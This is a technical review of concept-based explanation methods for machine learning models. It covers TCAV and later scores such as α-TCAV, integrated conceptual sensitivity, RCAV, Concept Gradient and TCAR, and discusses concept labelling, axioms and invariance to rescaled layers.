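# Concept-based explanations of machine learning models: formal criteria and model-agnostic methods

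## What a concept explanation is and what access it needs

A concept explanation accounts for a machine learning model's predictions in terms that people use, such as stripes, wheels or a smile. It belongs to explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to make trained models' behaviour understandable. The explanation is usually a concept score, a number for how much one human-understandable property matters to a prediction. In the standard example, a classifier recognises zebras in photographs, and its users want to know how much it relies on the stripes. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV, the best-known score of this kind, which uses gradients inside the network to measure how much "striped" influences "zebra".

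### Concepts in place of pixels

Feature attribution, the older approach, gives each feature of the input a share of the credit for one prediction. In a photograph the features are pixels, and the shares are shown as a saliency map, a heat map laid over the picture. If the map for a zebra photograph highlights the animal's flank, the prediction could depend on the stripes, the outline of the body or the contrast with the grass. The map cannot separate these because they occupy much the same pixels. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the field (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025), makes the general point that knowing which part of an image a network relies on may not explain what it detects there. Each map also covers only one picture, so anyone who wants a conclusion about zebras in general has to go through the maps by hand.

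Kim and colleagues tested how well people read saliency maps. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image, and varied how often the caption was right. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions showed whether it had learned to use the image or the caption. Fifty people then rated the importance of each from saliency maps. They correctly identified which mattered more only 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

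That experiment also illustrates faithfulness, the agreement between an explanation and what the model does. If a network recognises cabs from the written word "cab", an explanation based on yellow paint is unfaithful, however sensible it sounds.

Participants in the 2017 experiment did not read concept scores, however, so it is evidence against saliency maps but does not show that concepts do better. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, later tested concept explanations with 125 people. Participants predicted the model's output correctly 64.8% of the time on average when given explanations with eight concepts and 60.0% when given example images instead, but individual results varied far more than that gap. The share of concepts in a picture that participants recognised also fell from 71.7% with eight concepts to 56.8% with 32. The case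 for concepts over pixels is plausible, but there is little evidence that people understand models better through concepts.

Poeta and colleagues distinguish four kinds of concept in the literature: human-defined attributes, unnamed clusters of similar samples found by an algorithm, prototypes taken from training examples, and fragments of text descriptions. Concept scores like the one in the zebra-and-stripes example mostly concern human-defined attributes and describe how such an attribute relates to an output class. Other concept explanations link a concept to a particular unit inside the network or show what a learned concept looks like.

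### Notation, and local and global scores

Let f be the model and x an input. A neural network computes its output layer by layer, so one can split it at any layer and write f = g∘r, which means f(x) = g(r(x)). The function r maps the input to the activations of the chosen layer, and g maps those activations to the output, for instance the probability of "zebra". When only the decision matters, ŷ(x) denotes the yes/no prediction, which is +1 if the model predicts zebra and −1 otherwise. A classifier with many classes can be treated as a set of yes/no classifiers, one per class.

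The concept label c(x) records whether, or how strongly, the concept is present in x. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as any function from inputs to the interval from 0 to 1. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues, 2024) uses a range from −1 to +1, and the formula 2c − 1 converts the first scale to the second. The second scale is convenient because the product ŷ(x)c(x) is then +1 when prediction and concept agree, as when the model predicts "zebra" for a striped animal or "not zebra" for a plain horse, and −1 when they disagree.

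The definition of c(x) does not involve the model f. A photograph of a zebra contains stripes whether or not they affect the output of f, so a concept score has to relate the presence of stripes to the behaviour of f.

A local score concerns one input, and a global score concerns a population of inputs, such as all the zebra photographs in a dataset. *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) defines the local score as f(x) − f(x̃), where x̃ is the same picture with the concept masked out, and its global score starts from the average of these differences. For example, masking the stripes might lower the probability of "zebra" from 0.95 to 0.35 in one photograph, from 0.90 to 0.40 in a second and from 0.92 to 0.82 in a third. The local scores would then be 0.60, 0.50 and 0.10, and their average would be 0.40.

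An auditor of the whole model wants the average, and with it doesn't have to reconcile conflicting local explanations. But the average hides the third photograph, where something other than the stripes led to the prediction. It also depends on the population, so the same model would get a lower global score if the set contained more photographs like the third.

All of these scores are called post hoc because they explain a model that has already been trained. A concept bottleneck model has the explanation built in, because it first predicts a list of concepts from the input and then computes its output from that list. A reader can trace a prediction back to its concepts and correct any wrong concepts by hand, but the model has to be built this way from the start or rebuilt.

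### Three kinds of access

Methods for scoring concepts differ in how much access to the model they need. The least demanding need only black-box access, which means the analyst can submit inputs and read outputs but cannot see weights, activations or gradients. Such methods are model-agnostic, because every model that can be queried has inputs and outputs. They still differ in which outputs they need. The masking score above requires probabilities, so it cannot be computed if the interface returns only a label. The scores of Feng and colleagues require only the predicted label ŷ(x).

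A second group of methods reads the activations r(x) of an internal layer. An analyst can train a small classifier to tell striped from unstriped pictures by their activations, and so find out whether the layer carries information about stripes. A successful classifier shows that the network could use this information, but not whether it does, because the output of g may not depend on it.

Gradients close part of that gap. The gradient of g at r(x) gives the rate at which the output changes as the activations move in any direction, including one that represents stripes. TCAV and most of its successors work this way, so they need access to both the layer and the gradient.

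Each additional access requirement excludes some models. Users can reach many commercial models only through an interface, which rules out the second and third kinds of access regardless of architecture. Other models are fully open but have no useful gradients. A random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, is the usual example. Each tree sends an input through a series of threshold tests to a leaf with a fixed answer, and a slight change to the input nearly always leads to the same leaf. The derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere and does not exist at the thresholds where the output jumps. The forest also has no hidden layer of the kind that r describes.

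Feng and colleagues used this generality to make a comparison that no gradient method could have made, between a random forest and a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) on a dataset of labelled photographs. Both models reached 87% accuracy, but their concept scores differed. For the class "cat", the forest's predictions were more strongly associated with "tail", "torso" and "leg", and the logistic regression's with "eye".

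A score computed from outputs alone cannot show whether a network represents stripes internally, or at which layer. A developer who wants to repair the network may need to know this.

### Where concept labels come from

A concept explanation needs a source for c(x), and the most trusted source is human annotation. The dataset behind the comparison of forest and regression has expert labels for 64 concepts, and Broden, which many concept studies use, has labels for more than 1,190. Few applications have similar labels, and commissioning them is expensive.

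An analyst can also define a concept by example, with a set of pictures that show it and a set of random pictures for contrast. Kim and colleagues found that 30 images from a search engine were enough in some cases. The drawback is that the resulting concept also includes things associated with the examples. When they defined the concept "CEO" with pictures and ranked photographs of stripes by similarity to it, pinstripes ranked highest, presumably because the CEOs in the pictures wore suits.

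More recent work often uses another model to label concepts. A vision-language model, trained on images together with text, can measure how similar a picture is to the phrase "a striped animal", or answer a yes/no question about it. In 2024, Feng and colleagues asked BLIP-2, an image captioning model, about each concept in eleven wordings and counted the "yes" answers. When they accepted a concept on more than one "yes", they detected 95% of the concepts that were present, but only 51% of all labels were right. Requiring more than five raised accuracy to 81% but lowered the share of present concepts they detected to 77%. They judged this reliable, which seems generous, because when most concepts are absent from most pictures, a model can reach high accuracy by mostly answering "no".

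Later work is more cautious. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) examined three kinds of concept bottleneck model trained on labels from vision-language models. On some tasks, these labels differed considerably from expert labels, even when experts had written the concept descriptions. The models often predicted the right class despite poor concepts, so good accuracy on the final task did not show that the labels were good. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) proposed a compromise: experts label a small part of the data, and the method spreads those labels to similar pictures, using the vision-language model only to judge similarity. With experts labelling as little as 1% of the data, the resulting concepts were more accurate than those from the vision-language model alone.

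The accuracy of concept labels matters for model-agnostic scores as much as for any others, though the term "model-agnostic" tends to obscure this. Suppose a classifier predicts "zebra" for 100 photographs, all of which show stripes. With perfect labels, 100% of the predicted zebras are labelled striped. With a labeller that catches 77% of the concepts present, the figure drops to about 77%, even though the model has not changed.

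The choice of labelled dataset can distort an explanation more than individual errors can. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene classifier using two different sets of labelled images. One of their methods, which was fully model-agnostic, fitted a sparse linear formula to predict the classifier's output from the human concept labels. For the class "hockey arena", the top concepts were "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard" with the first dataset, but "plaything" and "road" with the second. This is probably partly because the two sets show different things; dogs appear in 12% of the images in one and 0.5% in the other. Methods with more access to the model were also sensitive to the choice of dataset. The directions that TCAV fitted for the same concept in the two datasets were close to perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1. Ramaswamy and colleagues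 recommend using labelled images that resemble the model's training data. This is sound advice, but users of a closed commercial model may not know what that data was.

A method that does without a labelled dataset depends on something else instead. For their masking method, Tokas and colleagues use a vision-language model to find suitable pictures and the region to mask in each. They warn that such a model can represent "baldness" and "male" in nearly the same way, so they add a correction step to separate such concepts.

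### What an axiom does

Because there are many ways to compute a score, two methods will often disagree about the same model. Feature attribution has the same problem. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They consider it usually pointless to ask which of two such explanations is correct before deciding what requirements an explanation must satisfy. An axiom is such a requirement, stated precisely enough that one can prove whether a method meets it.

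One axiom requires the contributions of the concepts, plus a baseline, to add up to the model's output. If the output for "zebra" is 0.8 and the baseline is 0.1, then contributions of 0.5 for stripes and 0.2 for the mane satisfy the axiom, while contributions of 0.5 and 0.4 violate it. Checking this doesn't require a benchmark. A proof that a method always satisfies the axiom holds for every model and dataset within the proof's assumptions, whereas an experiment covers only the cases it tests. Axioms can also be used to derive methods. Feng and colleagues start from three axioms and derive scores that need only predictions and concept labels.

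However, these axioms are mostly useful for ruling methods out. A method that returns zero for every concept treats identical models identically, but it is useless. Reasonable axioms can also conflict, and Sarpong and Commey point to a proof that no feature-attribution method satisfies even a small set of desirable axioms together. Axioms about the score also take c(x) as given, so a method can satisfy them even when the labels are bad.

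The criteria proposed for concept scores fall into five groups:

- Invariance means that changes which should not matter leave the score alone; in the leading case, implementation invariance, two models with identical outputs on every input receive identical explanations.
- Completeness has two senses, since it can mean that the concepts alone suffice to recover the model's predictions (a completeness score measures how nearly they do) or that the concepts' contributions and a baseline add up to the output, which is attribution completeness.
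- Under linearity, the score for a population is the sum of the impacts on its individual inputs, each worked out without regard to the others.
- Conditional dependence counts a concept as important only if the prediction still varies with it among inputs that agree on the other concepts.
- The causal concept effect, which Gupta and Narayanan (2024), in *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement*, present as a remedy for scores that mistake correlation for influence, is the change in the model's average output when someone intervenes to add or remove the concept.

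## Scores from gradients: TCAV and its successors

TCAV is older than most of these criteria, and the methods that followed mostly fix problems with it. Kim and colleagues represented a concept as a direction in an internal layer and checked whether a small move in that direction raised the output for a class.

### Computing a TCAV score

The analyst starts with a set of striped pictures and a set of random ones, and computes the chosen layer's activations r(x) for each picture x. If the layer is a grid with several channels, the analyst flattens its activations into a vector, so a 14 × 14 layer with 512 channels gives a vector of 100,352 numbers.

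The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the striped pictures from the random ones by their activations. The boundary between the two groups is a hyperplane, the equivalent of a flat surface in many dimensions. The CAV, v, is the vector of length 1 that stands at right angles to this boundary and points to the striped side. (Some later variants skip the classifier and use the difference between the two groups' mean activations.)

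So far the rest of the network has played no part. It enters through g, which for TCAV gives the logit of the class, the raw score that the network later converts into a probability. The conceptual sensitivity at input x is the directional derivative of g along v:

S(x) = lim(ε→0) [g(r(x) + εv) − g(r(x))] / ε = ∇g(r(x)) · v

If S(x) is positive, a slight move in the "striped" direction raises the zebra logit for that photograph. The TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs for which S(x) is positive.

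Suppose the layer has only two units, the CAV for "striped" is v = (0.6, 0.8), and the analyst has five photographs of zebras.

| Photograph | Gradient of the zebra logit | S(x) | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 | yes |
| 2 | (1, 0.5) | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 | yes |
| 3 | (0.5, −0.25) | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 | yes |
| 4 | (−1, 1) | −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2 | yes |
| 5 | (1, −2) | 0.6 − 1.6 = −1.0 | no |

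Four of the five values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. The usual interpretation, also given in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025), is that a score near 1 means the concept pushes predictions towards the class, a score near 0 means it pushes them away, and a score near 0.5 means it has no consistent effect.

Related concepts such as brown hair and black hair tend to have similar CAVs, so Kim and colleagues also trained classifiers to separate one concept from related ones instead of from random examples, for instance stripes from dots and meshes. Many of their published results use these relative CAVs. The resulting score depends on the choice of comparison concepts as well as on the concept itself.

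### The significance test

A linear classifier will produce a CAV from any two sets of pictures, including two random ones. As a safeguard, Kim and colleagues retrained each CAV many times, typically 500, with a different random set each time. They used a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differed from 0.5, and dropped the CAVs for which it did not. For zebras, this removed a layer in which "dotted" had misleadingly scored high.

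Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) point out in *Best of both worlds* that the published software works slightly differently. It compares the concept's scores with those of CAVs trained on random pictures, which need not average 0.5. Recent studies often use far fewer runs. *E-TCAV* (2026), for example, uses 30 CAVs per concept and a two-sided t-test at the 0.05 level.

The number of runs affects the significance test more than it should. Suppose a concept's scores average 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Tested against 0.5, 30 runs give a t-statistic of about 0.8, which is not significant, while 500 runs on the same network and concept give about 3.4, which is. The test can show that the average differs from 0.5, but not whether the concept matters, which is what an analyst wants to know.

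In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) measured how often the test raises false alarms. They tested GoogLeNet, an image classifier, on concepts and classes that ought to be unrelated, pairing colours with the class "apron" and textures with "great white shark". TCAV with its t-test reported a significant effect every time. They proposed a permutation test instead, which shuffles the concept labels among the example pictures, trains a CAV on each shuffled set, and counts how many of these CAVs score at least as far from neutral as the real one. Combined with their own sensitivity score, described below, the permutation test produced no false alarms after correction for multiple testing.

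The new test accounted for only part of the improvement. For the shark textures, before the correction, the permutation test alone lowered TCAV's false alarms from 100% to 60%, and adding the new score lowered them to 13%. Some of these alarms may have been real effects, because nobody knows for certain that GoogLeNet ignores colour when it recognises aprons.

### Tests with known answers

In their original paper, Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV on the networks they had trained on captioned pictures of cabs and cucumbers. For each class, they built one CAV from pictures and another from captions, with the pixels outside the caption shuffled. For cabs, the picture concept scored high in every network, and every network classified cabs well without captions. For cucumbers, the picture concept's score rose as the captions became less reliable, and so did accuracy without captions. TCAV therefore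 did well in this test, which used two very distinct concepts.

They also applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. At grade 1, TCAV gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with grade 2, and the network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. A doctor who saw the result said she would want to tell the model to give that sign less weight.

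Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*. They trained 16 networks to detect one skin-lesion concept each, such as pigmentation or a pigment network, and balanced the training images on six other concepts so that each network had one known target. TCAV passed if it ranked the target first, and significantly above random CAVs, in at least six of eight settings. It passed for 11 of the 16 networks and failed for all four that used a vision transformer, a newer architecture than the convolutional networks on which Kim and colleagues developed the method. A method that edits the images and measures how the output changes identified all 16 targets. The concept labels came from another model, not from experts, but TCAV used the same labels as the networks it was tested on, which if anything should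 have helped it.

### What the count leaves out

The TCAV score depends only on the signs of S(x). In the example above, the five sensitivities average 0.46. If they were instead 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and −5, the average would be −0.99. A move towards stripes would then lower the zebra logit considerably on average, yet the TCAV score would still be 0.8. Kim and colleagues acknowledged that a measure could take magnitude into account, but they preferred the share of positive values because it is easy to interpret.

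The count loses even more information near the output. The last step in most classifiers is linear, so if r ends at the last hidden layer, g(h) = w·h + b for some weights w and constant b. The gradient of g is then always w, so S(x) = w·v is the same for every photograph. Either all the zebra photographs count as positive or none do, so the score can only be 1 or 0. *Concept Gradient* (Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2022) leaves the last hidden layer out of one of its TCAV comparisons for this reason.

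Averaging over many CAVs hides the problem, because scores that are each 0 or 1 can average to any fraction in between. At this layer, an average of 0.7 means only that 70% of the CAVs had a positive product with w, and it doesn't measure differences between zebras.

The effect also occurs in practice. Rahman and colleagues ran the TCAV implementation in Captum, an open-source library, with its default settings, and 95.8% of the scores were exactly 0 or 1. The implementation identified none of the three known targets they tried it on.

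*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) keeps the CAV but replaces the count with an average. Each input contributes Φ(αS(x)) instead of 0 or 1, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. With α = 1, the score is 0.62 for the five photographs in the table and 0.40 for the altered set with one large negative value, while the ordinary TCAV score is 0.8 for both. As α grows, the α-TCAV score approaches the ordinary one.

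The smooth version also helps with concepts that have almost no influence. Their sensitivities are close to zero, so small changes in the CAV can flip many of their signs at once, and collecting more examples may not fix this. Schnoor and colleagues derive two ways to choose α, assuming that the quantities involved are normally distributed. One of them turns the score into the probability that the underlying sensitivity is positive. This probability doesn't measure the size of the effect, so a concept with a tiny but certain positive effect would score close to 1.

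### Saturated gradients: integrated conceptual sensitivity

A gradient describes how the output would respond to a slight change in the input. It can be tiny even when a concept has had a large effect on the output. Suppose stripes have raised a photograph's zebra logit from 0 to 5, and so its probability from 0.5 to 0.993. Because the probability is now close to 1, its slope with respect to the logit is only about 0.007. A sensitivity computed from the probability would make stripes look irrelevant, although they raised it by 0.493.

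Schrouff and colleagues dealt with this by borrowing from integrated gradients, a feature-attribution method that adds up gradients along a path from a neutral starting point to the actual input. If h₀ is the starting point in the layer, integrated conceptual sensitivity is

ICS(x) = [(r(x) − h₀) · v] × ∫₀¹ ∇g(h₀ + t(r(x) − h₀)) · v dt

The first factor is how much further the input lies along the concept direction than the starting point. The second is the average sensitivity along the path between them. In the example, the distance is 5 and the average sensitivity is 0.0986, so their product is again 0.493. The global score is the mean of ICS over the class, so it depends on the magnitude of each input's ICS.

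The analyst chooses the starting point, which can be the activations of a black image or the input's own activations with some of the concept removed, h₀ = r(x) − λv. With the second choice, the score needs no integral and equals g(r(x)) − g(r(x) − λv), the drop in output when the activations move back along the CAV. Different starting points can give different scores, and the scores do not in general satisfy attribution completeness.

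Their main test, in 2021, used pictures of red or green bars that were either horizontal or vertical, with colour unrelated to orientation. They trained a small network to recognise the orientation, and it reached 100% accuracy on test images. Colour was still significant under TCAV in two of the three layers, because the network encoded it anyway. ICS was close to 0 for colour and about 0.5 or −0.5 for orientation.

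This result supports ICS over TCAV, but saturation may not be the reason. Unlike TCAV, ICS integrates along a path and averages values instead of counting their signs. The plain sensitivities for colour were already smaller than those for orientation, so averaging them might have removed much of the error without any integration.

Schrouff and colleagues also ran a user study, which is better evidence that concepts help people than the studies in the previous section. They asked 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners to predict whether a network would label each of 40 pictures "zebra". Participants with no explanation were right 69% of the time, and those with global concept scores were right 65% of the time. Those who also saw ICS scores for each picture were right 82% of the time. The gain was larger when the network was correct. When the network was wrong, which is when an auditor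 most needs help, accuracy rose from 68% to 74%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Curved outputs: a finite step

TCAV approximates everything between the chosen layer and the output with a straight line. Suppose the output depends on the position h along the concept direction as g(h) = h − h², which rises at first and then falls. At h = 0.4 the slope is 0.2, so TCAV counts the input as positive. But moving one unit along the direction lowers g from 0.24 to −0.56.

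Pfau and colleagues therefore take an actual step. Their method, robust concept activation vectors (RCAV), computes

s(x) = g(r(x) + δv) − g(r(x))

where g is now the predicted probability and δ is the step size, which they set to 10. This is close to ICS with part of the concept removed, except that RCAV steps forwards from the input. It needs no gradients, but the analyst must be able to overwrite the activations and run the rest of the network from there.

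RCAV's global score for a class is the share of inputs with s(x) ≥ 0, minus 0.5. Because it counts inputs as TCAV does, it has the same two weaknesses. Pfau and colleagues note that the score is always 0.5 or −0.5 when the last step is linear, and they observed that scores became more extreme as the chosen layer got closer to the output.

To test individual scores, they trained a network with a known flaw. They raised the contrast of the cancerous samples in CAMELYON16, a set of microscope images of lymph node tissue, so that the network could use contrast as a shortcut. They then changed the contrast of each test image by 3% and recorded how much the prediction moved. RCAV's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with these measured changes, while TCAV's sensitivities had a correlation of −0.09, no better than chance.

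That comparison exaggerates the gap between the two methods because it used an early layer, where TCAV does worst. TCAV's sensitivities correctly ranked a random pair of images by contrast sensitivity 45% of the time at that layer, but 68% to 70% of the time at three later layers. RCAV was correct 83% to 92% of the time across all four. TCAV's weaker result at the early layer fits the diagnosis, since the straight-line approximation has to cover more layers from there.

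RCAV did much worse on pictures of clothes with artificial textures, where it ordered 64% of pairs correctly and TCAV ordered 53%. Pfau and colleagues traced this to the CAV itself. Adding a texture moved the activations in different directions for different pictures, so no single vector could represent the change, and a better step along v is of little use when v describes the concept poorly.

### Concepts that bend: Concept Gradient

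Bai and colleagues give up the fixed direction. They train a second network to predict the concept from the activations, usually by fine-tuning a copy of the original. Let h = r(x), and let q(h) be this network's estimate of how strongly the concept is present. For one concept, the Concept Gradient is

CG(x) = ∇q(h) · ∇g(h) / ‖∇q(h)‖²

The formula is derived by working out how the output changes when the concept q increases by a small amount t. Of the many changes to h that increase q by t, the smallest is t∇q(h)/‖∇q(h)‖². The output changes by the dot product of this change with ∇g(h), which is t × CG(x). With a single activation, this is the chain rule, dg/dq = (dg/dh)/(dq/dh).

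If q is linear, its gradient is the same everywhere and serves as the CAV. CG(x) then always has the same sign as S(x), so counting its positive values would give the ordinary TCAV score, but the two can differ in size. Bai and colleagues give an example in which the output is 0.1x₀ + x₁ and the concepts are x₀ and x₁, so the second matters ten times as much. If a hidden layer stores x₀ at one hundredth of its size, TCAV's sensitivities at that layer are 10 for the first concept and 1 for the second, which reverses the order. Concept Gradient gives 0.1 and 1. Bai and colleagues found little sign of such extreme scaling in real trained networks.

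Their largest experiment, in 2022, used photographs of 200 bird species with labels for 112 attributes such as bill shape and wing colour. For each photograph, they ranked the attributes by importance and checked what share of the bird's own attributes were in the top 30. The share was about 98% with Concept Gradient in all three networks they tried, and between 61% and 73% with TCAV's sensitivities.

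This test probably does not measure importance, because it rewards a method for listing what is in the picture, whether or not the network uses it. If a network recognised a species by its red plumage alone, a correct explanation should rank "red" far above the bird's other attributes, but the test would penalise that explanation.

The general form of Concept Gradient replaces the single fraction with a matrix, the pseudo-inverse of the gradients of all the concepts, to account for overlap between them. Suppose the output is x₀ + x₁ and the concepts are c₀ = x₀ and c₁ = x₀ + 0.1x₁. Their individual scores are 1 and about 1.09, but their joint scores are −9 and 10, because the output equals 10c₁ − 9c₀. The joint scores describe what happens when one concept changes and the other stays fixed, which is close to what conditional dependence requires. On the bird data, the joint version found only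 31% of the attributes in its top 30. Individual scores do agree better with human labels, as Bai and colleagues concluded, but that agreement is a different property from faithfulness.

### Concepts in several places: activation regions

Sometimes a concept has no single direction. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) describes a network that separates tigers, zebras, lions and cows. Suppose the activations for tigers cluster around (1, 1), zebras around (−1, −1), lions around (1, −1) and cows around (−1, 1). A straight line can separate any one of these animals from the other three, so a linear last layer can classify them all. But the striped animals, tigers and zebras, are at opposite corners, and no straight line separates them from the plain ones. The average activation is (0, 0) for both the striped and the plain animals.

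To fix this, they represent the concept as a region of the layer's activation space. They find the region by training a support vector machine with a radial kernel, which classifies a point by its distance from the labelled examples and can draw a curved boundary. The region can consist of separate pieces, here one around the tigers and another around the zebras. The global score, called TCAR, is the share of a class's inputs whose activations fall inside the region.

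"Concept Activation Regions: A Generalized Framework For Concept-Based Explanations" compares TCAR and TCAV scores with the human-labeled share of each class that shows the concept. The correlation was 1.00 for TCAR and 0.60 for TCAV on handwritten digits, 0.99 and 0.74 on heartbeat recordings, and 0.86 and 0.52 on the bird photographs. For example, TCAV incorrectly associated yellow wings with American crows. The comparison used the penultimate layer, where a nearly linear g tends to push TCAV scores to 0 or 1, so TCAV would have had difficulty tracking these shares.

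A more basic difficulty is that TCAR uses r but not g, so, like any method that only reads activations, it cannot show whether the network uses the stripes. TCAV's apparent errors on the crows may well be real, but a correlation with concept labels cannot establish that.

TCAR is more convincing as evidence of what a layer has learned to distinguish. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a network to predict deaths from prostate cancer using the records of 171,942 men. From its penultimate layer, they could identify each of the five standard cancer grades with 90% to 100% accuracy. The grade was not itself an input, but it can be calculated from two of the inputs, so the information was available to the network.

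## Changes that should leave a concept score unchanged

TCAV, its successors and TCAR depend on the activations of an internal layer, and two networks can compute the same function with different internal activations. If stripes matter to one network but not the other according to TCAV, a user who sees identical predictions from both cannot make sense of the difference. Some criteria therefore specify changes that should not affect a concept score.

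### Implementation invariance

The best known of these criteria, implementation invariance, comes from feature attribution. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call two networks functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for all inputs, however differently they are built. The criterion requires a method to give such networks identical attributions. They argue that attribution means dividing the credit for an output among the input features, and that implementation plays no part in this definition. In practice, a network often has more parameters than its function needs, so training can end at any of several settings that compute the same function, depending on the random starting values. An explanation should not depend on which of these settings training reaches.

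Gradients with respect to the input pass the test because the chain rule gives the same derivative whatever the intermediate steps. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) also lists SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, as passing, and DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation as failing. The two failing methods propagate credit backwards through the network layer by layer, using finite differences instead of gradients, and the chain rule does not generally hold for finite differences.

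A concept score computed only from predictions and labels does not change when an equivalent model replaces f. For example, the average of ŷ(x)c(x) over a population stays the same because every ŷ(x) stays the same and c(x) does not depend on the model. Like that average, the masking score f(x) − f(x̃) uses the model's outputs but not r or g, so it is also unchanged.

### A rescaled layer

TCAV's formula does contain r and g, and many different pairs of them give the same f. Take a layer with two units, z = (z₁, z₂), and let the zebra logit be g(z) = z₁ − z₂, whose gradient is (1, −1) everywhere. Suppose the classifier that separates striped pictures from random ones has the boundary 2z₁ + z₂ = 4, and therefore the normal (2, 1). The sensitivity is

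(1, −1) · (2, 1) = 2 − 1 = 1

for every photograph, so the TCAV score is 1. (Shortening the CAV to length 1 would divide the sensitivity by √5 and leave its sign alone.)

Now double the first unit, so that the layer contains z′ = (2z₁, z₂), and let the next step undo the change: g′(z′) = z′₁/2 − z′₂. Every output is the same as before. The gradient is now (0.5, −1). The classifier's boundary, written in the new coordinates, is z′₁ + z′₂ = 4, so its normal is (1, 1). The sensitivity becomes

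(0.5, −1) · (1, 1) = 0.5 − 1 = −0.5

and the TCAV score falls from 1 to 0, although the two networks compute an identical function.

Real networks allow this change. Many use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If a unit's incoming weights and bias are doubled and its outgoing weights are halved, the network's output stays the same, and training could have produced either version.

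Concept Gradient corrects some scaling errors, but not this one. Its score changes from 1/5 = 0.2 in the first network to −0.5/2 = −0.25 in the second. An analyst can avoid the problem by standardising each unit's activations before fitting the classifier and taking the gradient with respect to those standardised activations. Standardising removes the effect of rescaling individual units, but not the effect of changes that mix several units.

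A developer may not want full implementation invariance in a score computed from one layer. Two networks might give the same output for every input even though one detects stripes in its third layer and the other only in its tenth, and someone who has to repair them needs to know that. But rescaling a unit doesn't move information between layers or create new features, so a score that changes sign because of it is hard to defend.

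### Directions from class means

The difference between the two groups' mean activations is a safer choice of CAV. Suppose that in the original layer this difference, d, is also (2, 1). The sensitivity is again 1. Doubling the first unit turns d into (4, 1), and the sensitivity is

(0.5, −1) · (4, 1) = 2 − 1 = 1.

Let an invertible matrix A transform the layer, so that z′ = Az and g′(z′) = g(A⁻¹z′). The gradient becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀ∇g and the difference of means d becomes Ad, so their dot product is unchanged: ∇gᵀA⁻¹Ad = ∇g · d. The classifier's normal w becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀw, so A generally does not cancel in its dot product with the gradient. The difference of means stretches with the layer because it is a displacement between two points, whereas the normal is a set of weights that must shrink when the activations grow to keep the classifier's answers the same.

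The sensitivity keeps its size only if the analyst leaves d at its natural length. If d is shortened to length 1, the sensitivity is 0.45 in the first network and 0.24 in the second, though the sign and therefore the TCAV score still agree. The argument also covers only linear changes. Suppose a single unit z has activations 1 and 6 for two striped pictures, and 4 and 4 for two random ones, and that the logit equals z. The means are 3.5 and 4, so the striped direction points towards smaller z and the sensitivity is negative. If another network stores z² and takes the square root afterwards to get the same logit, the means are 18.5 and 16, and the sensitivity is positive.

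*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) derives the difference of means in another way. It predicts the activations from the concept label, the reverse of what a classifier does, and calls the result a pattern-based CAV. With yes/no labels, this CAV is exactly the difference of means. The paper also proves that scaling up one unit's activations by some factor shrinks the unit's weight in an unpenalised logistic regression by the same factor.

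Besides scaling, they object that a classifier's normal can differ from the direction in which the concept moves the activations. Suppose one unit responds to stripes and to the brightness of the background, and a second responds to brightness alone. The best classifier for stripes subtracts the second unit from the first to cancel the brightness, so its normal is close to (1, −1). But adding stripes to a picture moves only the first unit, in the direction (1, 0). If the output depends on the second unit alone, stripes have no effect on it, but the classifier's CAV gives a sensitivity of −1. The difference of means gives 0 if the striped and random pictures are equally bright on average.

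### The FunnyBirds experiment

To test this on trained networks, Pahde and colleagues used FunnyBirds, a program that draws artificial birds from interchangeable parts. They defined ten classes by one part each. Four classes were defined by a yellow beak of a particular shape, and six by a wing of a particular shape and colour. All other parts varied at random, so an accurate network had to use the defining part. Each class had 500 training and 100 test images. They trained three standard image networks and computed the TCAV score for each class's defining part at the last convolutional layer.

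They reported the distance of the score from 0.5, which is at most 0.5. Pattern-based CAVs averaged this maximum in all three networks. CAVs from four kinds of linear classifier also reached it in ResNet18, but not in VGG16 or EfficientNet-B0. For some pictures in VGG16, small negative contributions from the background outweighed the positive contribution from the wing.

The measure is lenient because it counts a score of 0 as much as a score of 1, so a CAV that consistently pointed the wrong way would also get a perfect result. The experiment did not report scores for parts that were irrelevant to the network's task, so it could not reveal false positives.

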